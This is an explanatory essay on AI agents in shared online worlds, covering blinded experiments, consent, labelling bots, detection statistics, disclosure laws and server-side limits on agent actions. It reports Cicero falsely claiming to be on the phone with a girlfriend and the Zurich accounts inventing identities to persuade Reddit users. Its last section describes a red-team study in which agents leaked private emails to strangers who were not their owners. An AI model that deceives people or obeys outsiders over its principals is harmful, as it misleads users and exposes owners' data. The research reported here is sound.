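Researchers often have a good reason to hide that a player is an AI agent. A player who knows that the opponent is software may test it for odd weaknesses or stop taking the match seriously, which makes the result poor evidence of how people ordinarily play. Blinding, or keeping participants from knowing which condition they are in, avoids this. Three well-known experiments used it with very different kinds of consent.

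#### AlphaStar, 2019

AlphaStar was DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game with a ranked one-on-one ladder. In July 2019 Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder. Players could opt in to a chance of facing it through a pop-up, and could change their choice at any time from a menu. Blizzard told them that AlphaStar would play anonymously and that wins and losses would count towards their rating as usual.

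Players who opted in knew they might face AlphaStar but not in which matches, while those who declined continued to face only human opponents. The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each of the game's three races and reached Grandmaster level with all of them, ranking above 99.8% of ranked human players. Players traded guesses online about which accounts were AlphaStar's, so the blinding was imperfect, but DeepMind got a credible measurement and the experiment caused little lasting complaint.

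The two-player format made consent much easier to enforce, because the server could make sure that AlphaStar never played anyone who had declined.

#### Cicero, 2022

Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so lying to an ally is part of the game. Meta's agent Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, using an account that looked like any other. It faced 82 different people, each of whom met it about three times on average. Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

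Nobody told Cicero's opponents during the games that they were negotiating with software. Meta reported that no message sent in a game showed that anyone suspected it, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. The ethics of the experiment depend on what players had heard before they signed up, which is harder to establish than for AlphaStar, whose players opted in through a public button. If the league had told everyone that some opponents might be AI systems, Cicero's design was close to AlphaStar's. If players found out only after the games, they had consented to be deceived by each other but not to an experiment.

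Critics later cited Cicero as an example of an AI system that deceives people. In one exchange unrelated to strategy, a player asked where Cicero had been during an outage of about ten minutes, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Blinding only requires an agent to withhold the fact that it is an AI, so a researcher could have had Cicero ignore personal questions without spoiling the test.

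#### The University of Zurich on Reddit, 2024–2025

In November 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich began posting on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it. The researchers used accounts that posed as ordinary users and, over about four months, published more than 1,700 comments written by language models. In some comments, the accounts claimed identities that made the argument more persuasive, including a male survivor of statutory rape and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

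Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part in the study, and the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The forum's moderators later said that the researchers had also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

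The researchers told the moderators after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers had claimed that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. They decided not to publish it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

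The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible and that the risk of AI persuasion justified it. The second argument has some merit, since other people could run similar accounts for worse purposes and never tell anyone. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. Inventing the survivor also went far beyond concealing that a model had written a comment.

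Ethics committees are a partial safeguard. The Zurich committee could advise but not stop the work, and a company that pays for its own research often has no legal duty to submit it to one. A host who allows research should therefore require its own approval and write the committee's recommendations into the terms.

#### Agreeing in advance without knowing which match

Players can give general consent and still be blinded if they agree to the whole procedure before it starts. Suppose 400 players agree to a month-long study. The consent notice tells them that some opponents will be AI agents, what the researchers will record, who runs the study and how to leave. Each player then plays 20 matches, four of them against an agent, without being told which four. At the end of the month, every player receives a list of those four matches and has two weeks to ask the researchers to delete the data.

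All 400 volunteers will be a little suspicious in all 20 matches, and this could change how they play. Since they will be equally suspicious of human opponents, researchers can still compare matches against humans with matches against agents. Asking players after each match whether they thought their opponent was an agent would show how well the blinding worked. Volunteers may still differ from people who decline, which limits how far the result generalises, but researchers should accept this limitation.

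Consent is harder to get on a forum, because strangers can come across any discussion. The researchers could open a separate section for the study, with a notice at the entrance, and keep the agents inside it. The notice would inform people who only read as well as those who post. Second Life's privacy rules treat surveys in a similar way. A resident may put up a sign inviting people to click, or ask someone personally, but may not send questionnaires to whoever is nearby.

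### Accepting the terms, and what changes with children

An operator may argue that every player consented by accepting the terms of service. This argument is strongest for things any newcomer would expect. Someone who joins a combat game expects attacks, and if the entry screen announces AI opponents, continuing to play is reasonable evidence of agreeing to fight them.

Accepting terms of service is a poor way to consent to research or training when the clause appears on page thirty of a document few people read. Refusing may mean giving up friends, purchases and years of building, and a user who accepted the terms before AI agents existed can't have had them in mind. At the Second Life town hall, a mentor for new residents complained that companies take away users' choice by adding conditions that let them scrape users' data for AI training. Rosedale agreed that public availability doesn't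 obviously give anyone the right to reuse material. He also said that Linden Lab had not trained AI on content from the world and could not arbitrarily decide to do so, according to modemworld.me. Terms of service can set the rules for a place and tell people what to expect, but an operator should ask separately, at the time, for consent to recording, research and the use of a player's likeness, and let the player refuse without losing anything else. Disclosure laws, where they apply, entitle people to be told but don't give them a choice.

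Children can't give some of these kinds of consent on their own. In the United States, an online service generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, and research with children normally requires a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. A child's refusal should stand even if the parent has said yes.

The host first has to know who is a child. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with them. According to Fortune (2025), one of its characters had continued to flirt with an adult reporter after she told it that she was a child. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families suing Character.AI, welcomed the ban but said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy while doing so. In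 worlds like Second Life, where people can join without giving personally identifying information, checking everyone's age would help protect children but take some privacy from adults. Where a host can't tell who is a child, the safer default is to treat players as children for recording and research, and to restrict agents that form close personal relationships to places that check ages.

Jain raised another problem with withdrawal, the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent on the characters. A host that closes such a service should announce the date in advance and offer users some help from a person, unless the character is doing harm that must be stopped immediately.

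### Voices and likenesses

In May 2025 Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader into Fortnite. Players who recruited him could ask him questions aloud, and AI models composed his answers and spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who had voiced Vader in the films and had died the previous September. His family had agreed to it. (Epic had to correct the character soon after launch, when players got him to swear.)

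SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice performers, filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board within days. It accused Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that employs performers for the game, of replacing their work with an AI voice without notifying the union or bargaining over it. The union said it supported the right of performers and their estates to license digital replicas. It objected to the loss of work for other actors, who had imitated Vader's rhythm and tone in earlier games and could have done so again. Jones's family could consent to the use of his voice, but not on behalf of those actors, whose loss of work the union regarded as a matter for collective bargaining.

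Video game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024. The agreement that ended the dispute, which members ratified in July 2025 with about 95% of the vote, requires employers to disclose the use of a digital replica and get the performer's consent. The employer must describe the intended use reasonably specifically, so consent to one use doesn't cover every later use. Performers can also suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. This is an unusually practical way to withdraw consent, because without it a studio could keep producing a striking actor's lines from a replica. The suspension doesn't remove finished material from games people have already bought.

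These terms matter more for agents than for recorded dialogue. An actor can read her lines before she records them, but an agent that speaks in her voice produces sentences that neither she nor the studio has seen. Her consent therefore has to cover limits on what the character may talk about, and who can stop it if it goes beyond them.

Players have no such agreement. Meta recently withdrew an AI image feature three days after announcing it, following criticism from users and SAG-AFTRA. CMS, a law firm, reports that the feature drew on publicly posted content and that Meta had opted users in automatically. People reportedly received no notice when others tagged their accounts and used their content. People can't opt out of a feature they don't know about, and opting out would come too late for images that already exist.

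At the town hall, Rosedale described a more intimate possibility, which he called a crazy dream. An avatar would learn from what its user says and does, then remain in the world when the user logs out. The user could consent for herself, but an avatar trained on years of evening conversations would also have learned from her friends, and it might tell a stranger something said in confidence, using a friend's phrase. Those friends would have to consent too. If one of them later changed her mind, someone would need to know which conversations to remove before retraining the avatar.

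## Labelling agents so that people know what they are dealing with

Tom can refuse to trade bricks with Mason only if he knows that Mason is an agent. He can learn this from a label, a mark that identifies an account, avatar or message as automated. The label's designer has to decide what information to include and where people will see it.

### What to put on a label

A label should at least show that an account is automated, which is enough for someone who wants to avoid bots. *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*, by Second Life resident Bumping Pixels, suggested several changes to the platform's labels. Another resident, Dana Enyo, replied that all bots should be clearly identified so that people who came to meet humans could block them. Bumping Pixels, who had built a bot that copies messages between a Second Life group and the chat platform Discord, answered that most bots don't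 hold conversations, but greet visitors, send invitations or issue moderation warnings.

The word "bot" covers both a silent message relay and a character that holds long conversations. In *Add option in estate settings for allowing ConvAI bots*, some residents wanted to admit AI characters to their land while barring other bots, and at least one wanted the reverse. Linden Lab logged the request without promising a date. Bumping Pixels suggests that each owner state the bot's purpose, for example "Region moderation", which would help people choose which bots to block.

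A label can also name the owner. Under the same proposal, a bot's profile would link to the resident responsible for it, who would first have to confirm the link by email or from their own account. A bot without a confirmed owner couldn't log in. The confirmation would stop Ines from naming Tom as Mason's owner without his agreement. On X, owners can choose to link a bot account to the account that manages it, through the bot account's settings. An account name is enough for Tom, who only needs somebody to message, but a host investigating an incident needs an identifier that stays the same when the name changes.

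Supervision is the hardest thing to label because it changes from minute to minute. Ines could tick a box marked "supervised" and go to bed. It would be better for the server to prompt her now and then to confirm she is there, and show when she last answered. Mason's label might then read "Agent, clears land, owner Ines, last answered 3 hours ago", and Tom would know to call the host instead of waiting for her.

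### Where people will see it

Every position for a label works for some people and misses others.

| Position | Who sees it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Everyone who reads the chat or the list of players | An owner picks a human-sounding name, and the server adds no mark of its own |
| Avatar | People standing nearby | A player has switched off floating text, or is reading the chat from elsewhere |
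| Message | Readers of the conversation, including latecomers | Somebody crops the mark out of a screenshot |
| Profile | Anyone suspicious enough to click | Most people answer a message without opening the sender's profile |
| Voice | Listeners, including those who can't look at the screen | Somebody joins after the announcement, or shares a clip that starts later |

The server should add a short label beside a bot's name, so that the owner can't leave it out. A profile is a poor place for a warning, but it has room for details such as the owner's name and the bot's purpose, which can be one click away.

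Labels are harder to preserve in screenshots. A badge that the client draws beside a name is lost when somebody copies the text. A prefix inside the message, like the one Libera.Chat's etiquette suggested, stays with copied text but can be cropped out of a screenshot. A host can't control what happens to a screenshot on another site, but it can keep a permanent link to each message so that a doubtful reader can look up the original with its label.

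In voice chat, a written badge may not help, because players are often watching a fight instead of a list of names. An agent could announce itself when it joins, but players who arrive later would miss that. The server could play a short tone before each of the agent's remarks. This would be mildly irritating, but latecomers would hear it and most recordings would include it.

Labels can also make people look like software. Discord tags every message posted through a webhook, a tool that lets outside software post messages. Some people with dissociative identity disorder use a program called PluralKit, which posts through webhooks, so that each of their identities can appear under its own name. In *Make the bot tag on discord webhooks optional*, a request on Discord's support site, they said strangers mistook them for software because the word BOT appeared beside their messages. Several found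 this hurtful and were exhausted by having to explain it repeatedly.

One opponent replied that if the tag were optional, people who raid servers would remove it from their own webhooks and pass as ordinary members. Both sides have a point. Discord can tell how a message arrived but not who wrote it, yet the tag labels the writer based on how the message arrived. A separate mark for "posted by a person through an app" would suit PluralKit's users better than no mark, although Discord would still need to stop spammers from using it. Discord has since changed the tag's wording to APP, which is less insulting.

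### Unlabelled characters in Second Life

Second Life already had a form of labelling for bots when Linden Lab tried out AI characters on an island called Castaway Cove. Registering a bot sets a flag that scripts inside the world can read, as Second Life Wiki's *AGENT AUTOMATED* explains. Residents without such a script don't see the flag.

Chaser Zaks, in *Castaway Cove feedback*, complained that visitors couldn't tell which avatars were the characters. Another visitor asked Chaser Zaks, who was walking around, "Are you some kind of bot?" One character was called Greeter Bot, but others had names any resident might choose, such as J1ve and xXFireEmberXx. Chaser Zaks identified these by noticing that several accounts had been created at around the same time, then messaging them to ask. The characters replied that they were busy talking to someone else.

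According to the complaint, Linden Lab had not registered the characters as bots, though its own rules require residents to register theirs. That sets a bad example and limits landowners' control over their regions. They can bar bots, but modemworld.me's *Scripted Agent Access control for Second Life regions* (2023) explains that the block works only on registered ones.

Chaser Zaks wanted an "[NPC]" tag (for "non-player character", a character the game controls) above each character's head. Another resident, Gwyneth Llewelyn, asked why Second Life profiles didn't show that an avatar was registered as a bot, reasoning that anyone willing to register a bot would hardly object to others knowing. Llewelyn also suggested marking bots in a different colour on the map, showing how many avatars in a region were bots, and giving bots the surname "Bot" or the prefix "R.", which Isaac Asimov gave the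 robots in his novels.

The prefix is probably the best of these for chat, since it appears wherever the name does. The map colour and the count would help someone decide whether to visit a place. Linden Lab would not need to detect bots to do any of this, because it already has the list of registered ones.

### Reddit's name tags

Reddit announced a more visible system on 25 March 2026 in a post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways receive an [App] label. Reddit still removes spam and harmful bots, which make up many of the roughly 100,000 accounts it takes down each day. It may also ask for confirmation that a person is behind a suspicious account.

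Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit labels software built with its own Developer Platform tools "Developer Platform App" and other registered or identified automated accounts "App". Reddit notified the accounts it had already identified and asked developers to register the rest, which also gave it a way to contact them. Developers who registered by the end of June and planned to move their software to the Developer Platform might receive a bounty. Reddit also encouraged people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use, because the label applies to an entire account.

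Reports differ on where the label appears. Social Media Today says it is in the username. Help Net Security reports that Reddit previously labelled the content apps posted, and that from 31 March the labels would appear on account profiles instead. If a reader has to open the profile to see the label, it is less visible in an ordinary thread than under the old system, even though the new system covers more accounts.

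The label also doesn't show who owns a bot or what it does, beyond distinguishing between the two kinds of app. It doesn't apply to a person who posts text written by a model. Reddit acknowledged that such posts can feel "off" but left them to its communities and their voting. This approach is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether a person stands behind an argument, but it would not have satisfied the members of r/changemyview, whose rules required disclosure of AI-written comments before the Zurich experiment began.

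#### Checking for a person

Reddit's checks are meant to confirm that a person is using an account without learning who that person is. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman described them as rare. Posting too quickly can trigger one, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, and Reddit may restrict an account that fails.

Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks began with methods on the user's own device, such as Face ID and passkeys. Passkeys are login credentials that a person typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit was also considering World ID, a service that scans people's faces or eyes to establish that each is a distinct human. Reddit regards government identity documents as a last resort, for countries that require them.

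Reddit acknowledges that passkeys show only that "a human probably did something". They don't show whether the same human is behind forty other accounts. A stronger check such as World ID could show that, but even a perfect proof of personhood would establish only that a person controls the account, and readers want to know who is writing the replies. Ines could pass the check at eleven in the evening, hand the account to an agent and go to bed.

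By summer 2026 Reddit was also changing how bots connect. Engadget's *Old Reddit could be the next casualty of Reddit's war* reports that the company would gradually restrict new requests to its public API and require outside apps to run on the Developer Platform. Reddit will then know from how an account connects that it is automated, and can label it without waiting for its owner to volunteer. Agents that use the website through a browser, as a person does, avoid this route. These are the "web agents" Huffman addressed in his post, and Reddit still depends on detection to identify them.

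### Why a detector can't replace registration

Even a very good detector, used instead of registration, would flag some people as agents. Suppose a world has 10,000 accounts, of which 200 (2%) are agents, and the detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 190 agents and 98 people.

The detector flags 190 of the 200 agents and 1% of the 9,800 people, which is 98 people. About a third of the 288 flagged accounts therefore belong to people, and ten agents are missed. So many people are flagged because the 1% error rate applies to a far larger group. With the same detector, the share of flagged accounts that belong to people depends heavily on how common agents are.

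| Agents among 10,000 accounts (illustrative) | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | about 100 | 84% |
| 200 | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |

If the host labelled every flagged account automatically, 98 people in the middle row would have the same complaint as PluralKit's users. The host could tighten the detector to flag only one person in a thousand, but it would then probably miss more agents. If the host ran the detector every week, each run would also add new mistakes unless the host kept a record of whom it had already cleared.

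Even a more accurate detector could show only that an account behaves like software, not who owns the agent, what it is for or whether anyone is watching it. Only the owner can supply these facts, so the host has to ask. Detection is still useful for finding agents whose owners didn't answer. When a detector flags an account, the host should check privately, as Reddit does, and have a person review the result before publicly labelling or banning the account.

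Second Life's history suggests that neither method works well alone. Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008) reported that even Linden Lab could not count the bots in its world without an intensive and potentially disruptive analysis of every account. Bots had detailed profiles, custom clothes, partners and payment information, and declaring themselves at login was optional. When Linden Lab added an account setting for bots the following year, nobody outside the company knew what it did. Nino (2009), in *Second Life users can flag accounts as bots, to no effect*, compared the setting to asking law-abiding gun owners to leave their names at the police station. Owners have little reason to register their agents unless hosts penalise undeclared agents and reward declared ones.

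### How well people recognise agents

In one experiment, children were quite good at spotting AI players, which might suggest that players can do without labels. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called DoppelBot that middle-school pupils played at a summer camp. Three to five pupils sat in one room, unable to see each other's screens, and chatted under code names with an equal number of AI players. Each AI player impersonated one pupil, using details such as their hobbies and favourite animal and copying the style of their messages. After 100 seconds of chat, the pupils voted on whom to eliminate. Each game had three rounds.

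On the first day, 79.3% of the votes went to AI players. By the second day, the pupils had filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which made the AI players more convincing, but the share still rose to 86.7%. The difference between the two days was not statistically significant (p = .10). A statistical model of 215 individual votes, which allowed for differences between players and rounds, gave stronger evidence that detection had improved.

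With three pupils and three AI players, a pupil who voted at random for another player would pick an AI player 60% of the time in the first round. Each pupil could also easily recognise their own impostor, because it claimed to be them. So the 79% is better than chance, but by less than it first appears.

To identify the AI players, the pupils used information that they had and the AI didn't. One asked what colour the wall was. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and an AI player answered six when only three were human. The share of messages that used such information rose from 3.0% to 15.4% between the days, and the pupils also coordinated their votes more. Such questions would probably work less well on a public server, where strangers aren't in the same room and an agent with access to the game can count the players.

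The pupils also knew that half the players were AI, which Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge made them more suspicious than people usually are online. The AI ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the paper appeared. A host can therefore learn little from the study about how often an unwarned player would notice a current agent. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, which Schumacher and colleagues describe, people failed to identify an AI imitation of a close friend or family member 44% of the time.

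On an ordinary server, even good judges would wrongly accuse many people of being agents. Suppose people judged every account correctly 80% of the time, whether it belonged to an agent or a person. Among the 10,000 accounts above, they would correctly accuse 160 agents and wrongly accuse 1,960 people, so more than nine in ten of the accused would be human. Labels therefore also protect people from suspicion, since a player who trusts the labels has less reason to interrogate everyone else.

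### What people do once they know

A label changes how people treat an agent, and several experiments have measured this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do fairly well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses.

In 2019, before today's language models, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on labelling bots. Nearly 700 people repeatedly played a cooperation game with either a human or a bot. The researchers told some players the truth about which it was and lied to others. The bot was better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people believed it was human. Their bias against bots persisted even after many rounds with a cooperative one.

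Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, asked the same question using a language model. Each of 30 participants, aged 18 to 29, played 50 rounds against each of three supposed opponents: a human, a program that followed fixed rules, and an AI agent based on a language model. GPT-4 Turbo actually chose the moves for all three. For the supposed human, an experimenter sat in another room and pretended to play. Each player earned three points if both cooperated and one if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned five points and the other got nothing. Participants received cash according to their scores.

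Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds when told their opponent was a human, 47.7% when told it was a language-model agent and 47.5% when told it was a rule-based program. The opponent was always the same, so what they had been told accounts for the difference of about three cooperative choices in 50 rounds. They also took about 14% longer to decide when they thought they were facing a person rather than a language-model agent.

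The average combines different results for men and women. Men cooperated in 58.4% of rounds with the supposed human, 51.1% with the declared language-model agent and 42.4% with the supposed rule-based program. Women cooperated with the rule-based program in 52.7% of rounds, significantly more than with the language-model agent. Because there were only 15 people of each sex, this difference is more a reason for caution about the averages than a finding about men and women. Most participants also used AI daily, and they may react less strongly than other people to being told they are facing an AI.

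Disclosure reduced cooperation modestly in this small study. Only owners who disclose their agents lose that cooperation, so owners have a motive to hide them. That is a good argument for penalising concealment, but not much of an argument against labels. If people cooperate less once they know they are dealing with an agent, some of their earlier cooperation depended on a false belief. Tom should be free to decide how generous to be to Ines's software.

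#### Labelling an agent's skill

Telling players how strong an AI opponent is may affect them differently from telling them that it is an AI. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) studied this in StarCraft II, mostly with simulated players. A Gemini model took the roles of novices and experts with written backgrounds and biases, then rated an AI opponent from 1 to 5. Some of these personas were told that the opponent had superhuman abilities, such as performing far more actions per minute than a person.

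In the simulation, the expert personas' fairness rating rose from 1.55 to 3.45 with disclosure, and their trust rating, which covered willingness to play the opponent again or learn from it, rose from 1.70 to 4.35. But the paper's table lists the lower ratings under an apparently human-level opponent, so it is unclear whether disclosure alone caused the change.

Chua and colleagues also recruited 32 human players, who, by contrast, rated the superhuman AI as less fair when they had been told about its abilities. Novices gave it an average of 3.50 without disclosure and 2.20 with it, intermediate players 4.25 and 2.67, and experts 3.75 and 3.00. Disclosure raised trust among novices and experts but lowered it among intermediate players. With 32 people divided among three skill levels and three conditions, each average is based on about four players, so the exact numbers mean little.

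The disagreement is still a reason to avoid testing labels on simulated players. A model playing a StarCraft expert may produce opinions about transparency that such a person could plausibly hold, whereas someone who has just lost to a machine may simply feel that the contest was hopeless. Chua and colleagues found that experienced personas who knew about the AI's abilities sometimes stopped trying to win and aimed only to survive longer. A host could reduce this problem by matching agents with players of similar strength. The label would then only need to identify the opponent as an agent, without advertising its abilities.

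### Labels and fiction

Game designers reasonably object that labels can break the fiction. A tavern keeper in a fantasy world is less convincing with "AI AGENT" floating above her head, and a label that reveals which guest is a machine weakens a mystery.

The objection is strongest where everyone already knows which characters the game controls. In a single-player game, a notice at the start is enough. The objection is weaker in a shared world, where a tavern keeper might be played by a person and players would behave differently if they knew. If they thought she was a person, they might confide in her or stay up late so as not to let her down. Whether a person is reading their messages is a fact about the real world, unlike her claim to have kept the inn for thirty years, which is part of the story.

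Most shared worlds already interrupt the fiction with health bars, usernames and guild tags, so a small mark on agents in the same style would add little disruption. A designer could also let players hide the mark after they have seen an entry notice, or give all agents a visible trait within the story, such as brass hands, and explain the trait when players enter. If a player sincerely asks whether a character is a person, the agent should step out of the role and answer truthfully.

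Guessing who is a bot can even be the point of the game, as it was for the pupils. Llewelyn made this exception for Castaway Cove, saying that residents could be left to guess if they were told about it when they joined. The notice then covers the whole island, so individual characters don't need labels.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. People must be told clearly, no later than the first interaction. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this duty. It also gave providers of existing systems that generate text, images, audio or video a few more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

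A provider needn't tell people that they are dealing with an AI agent when this is "obvious" to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, taking the circumstances into account. Greeter Bot would probably meet this test. J1ve surely would not, because an attentive resident could identify it only by investigating the account's age. An agent that regular players recognise at once but newcomers don't is a harder case, and a cautious provider would label it.

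Article 50 has a lighter rule for deepfakes in evidently fictional or artistic works, which allows a disclosure that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. It has no matching exception for conversations with an agent, so a studio can't rely on fiction alone to leave its tavern keeper unlabelled. The main duty falls on the provider, not on the host or on someone like Ines, who runs another company's agent for her own amusement. A host who wants every agent labelled has to require it in its own rules.

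California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers only systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must repeat this notice and suggest a break at least every three hours of continuous use.

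The law exempts a bot in a video game only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated subjects. A scripted shopkeeper easily meets these conditions, but a companion built on a language model may not meet them if only its instructions keep it on topic. Mason, who clears land and has no relationship with anyone, probably falls outside the law altogether.

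China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they require providers to tell users prominently that they are talking to AI. The December 2025 draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. As in California, the main concern is users' attachment to AI companions, so the rules fit an AI friend in a virtual world much better than an agent that mines ore or edits a map.

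Valve, which runs the Steam game store, requires developers to state whether their game uses AI to generate content while people play, and to describe the safeguards that keep the AI from producing illegal material. Steam shows a description of the AI use on the game's store page, and players can report illegal content through an in-game overlay. Buyers learn that a game contains AI-generated content, but not which characters are agents. The rule also doesn't cover agents that other players connect after the game is on sale.

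## Limiting what an agent can do

A label lets Tom know that Mason is an agent, but it doesn't stop Mason from breaking Tom's wall. Ines could try to prevent that by adding "clear only my own plot" to Mason's prompt, its model's instructions. The host could instead use server-side enforcement, where the server checks every block Mason tries to break and refuses any outside Ines's plot.

### Instructions or enforcement

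A prompt only makes some actions less likely. Mason may follow Ines's instruction for weeks, then mistake the castle for part of the road or lose track of the instruction in a long conversation. If the model then outputs a command to break the wall, the prompt can't block it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents in general and argues that only a check every action must pass gives a verifiable guarantee. Leaving the agent's own software to call the check isn't enough, because the software may skip the call.

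Game studios also learned from human cheats to have the server check players' requests. Roblox's *Security and cheat mitigation tactics* applies these checks to purchases as well as movement. When a player asks to buy a drink, the server itself has to look up the price, the player's money and the character's distance from the shop, then subtract the price. Unity's *Server authority* applies the same principle to achievements and high scores.

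Researchers who build AI characters rely much more on prompts than on guardrails that operate during play. In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 papers and found that 37 put a persona or other instructions in the prompt, while few used such guardrails. Relying on prompts is understandable in a single-player game, where a character that ignores its prompt spoils the scene for one person, but in a shared world it would affect other people too.

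Prompts are still useful, because a server can enforce only what it can measure. It can check whether a block lies inside Ines's plot, but not whether Mason is being rude or has falsely claimed that the host approved a road. A host needs instructions to prevent that kind of behavior, and should expect the instructions to fail sometimes.

Enforcement can also hinder an agent's work, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks raised the success rate of tool-using agents on a benchmark outside games. The checks helped with both safety and the work itself because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted data the agents needed for their tasks.

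Outside games, permission systems are still incomplete. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed whether systems require little effort from users, state their rules formally and enforce them deterministically, so that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. No system did all three. Eleven stated their rules with some formality, but none had a proof that the enforcement code followed them. An agent is probably easier to control in a game than in an office, because the game server already stores positions, ownership and balances as exact values.

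### What a host can limit

The strongest limit on an agent is its action set, the fixed list of actions that the world will carry out for it. If Mason's list has no action for starting a fire, nobody can persuade Mason to start one. But a single broad action, such as "run a server command", would allow almost anything. Roblox's *Securing the client-server boundary* warns developers against requests that let a client name any object for the server to delete. Mason's "remove" action should therefore accept only an ordinary block.

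To limit the area, the server compares the position of each affected block with a boundary. If it checked the character's position instead, Mason could stand on Ines's land and reach across the boundary. Fire, water and explosions can also spread across it after a legal action, so a host should leave them out of the action set or make them stop there.

A boundary doesn't help where Ines and Tom build on the same plot. The host could instead let Mason break only blocks that Mason placed. The server then has to record who placed each block and check that record at every request. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that enforcing a rule that depends on earlier events requires checking it while the agent is running.

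Roblox recommends using a "token bucket" to limit rates. In its chat example, each user has a bucket that holds five tokens, and sending a message uses one. The bucket regains one token every two seconds until it is full. A user with a full bucket can therefore send five messages at once, then one every two seconds. Roblox describes this in its code as five messages per ten seconds, but a user who starts with a full bucket can send about ten in the first ten seconds.

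That limit would be far too loose for an agent, which could keep sending thirty messages a minute all night. Block-breaking needs a separate limit. If Tom's wall has 600 blocks, Mason would demolish it in two minutes at five blocks a second, but would need an hour at ten blocks a minute. The slower rate gives somebody time to notice, though it doesn't save the wall by itself. The limit should also apply to all of an owner's agents combined, as Second Life's message cap does.

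To enforce a spending limit, the game server has to check the price of each purchase, the agent's balance and the amount the agent has already spent that day. It also has to reject invalid amounts. Roblox gives the example of a trade offer whose amount is NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is below zero or above the player's balance always returns false, so a server that runs only those two tests accepts an offer with no gold behind it. The game server can't cap Ines's separate bill for the model behind Mason, so she has to set that limit with the model provider.

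A host can limit which people an agent's messages and effects reach. Roblox gives the example of a lightning spell that shakes other players' screens. A well-designed server checks that the caster has the spell, last used it at least three seconds ago and is aiming within range, rather than passing every cast on to everyone. A host could treat chat the same way, for example by delivering an agent's messages only to people nearby who have accepted contact.

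Memory is harder to limit because it is usually stored on the owner's machine. The server can withhold other people's private messages from Mason, but it can't make Mason's software delete what it has already received. A studio that runs the characters itself has more control. In the live game that Guo and colleagues describe, the AI service stores nothing between requests, and the server sends it the state of the room and recent events each time, so the studio can choose what a character's model receives. Mian and colleagues found long-term memory in 31% of the papers they reviewed on AI characters.

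Finally, an agent needs a limit on whose instructions it follows. Ines launched Mason, but its model also reads what Tom says in chat and what strangers write on signs. All of this reaches the model as text, so it may follow a sentence that looks like an order, whoever wrote it.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on two models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner and could use Discord, an email account, and the files and command line of its own virtual machine. The agents were on a laboratory's chat server, not in a game, but like Mason they dealt with owners and strangers in the same channels.

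The agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, unless the request looked openly harmful. Some of these people had no connection with the laboratory, and the owners had never mentioned them. One agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another became suspicious and refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but still gave away the owner's private email address.

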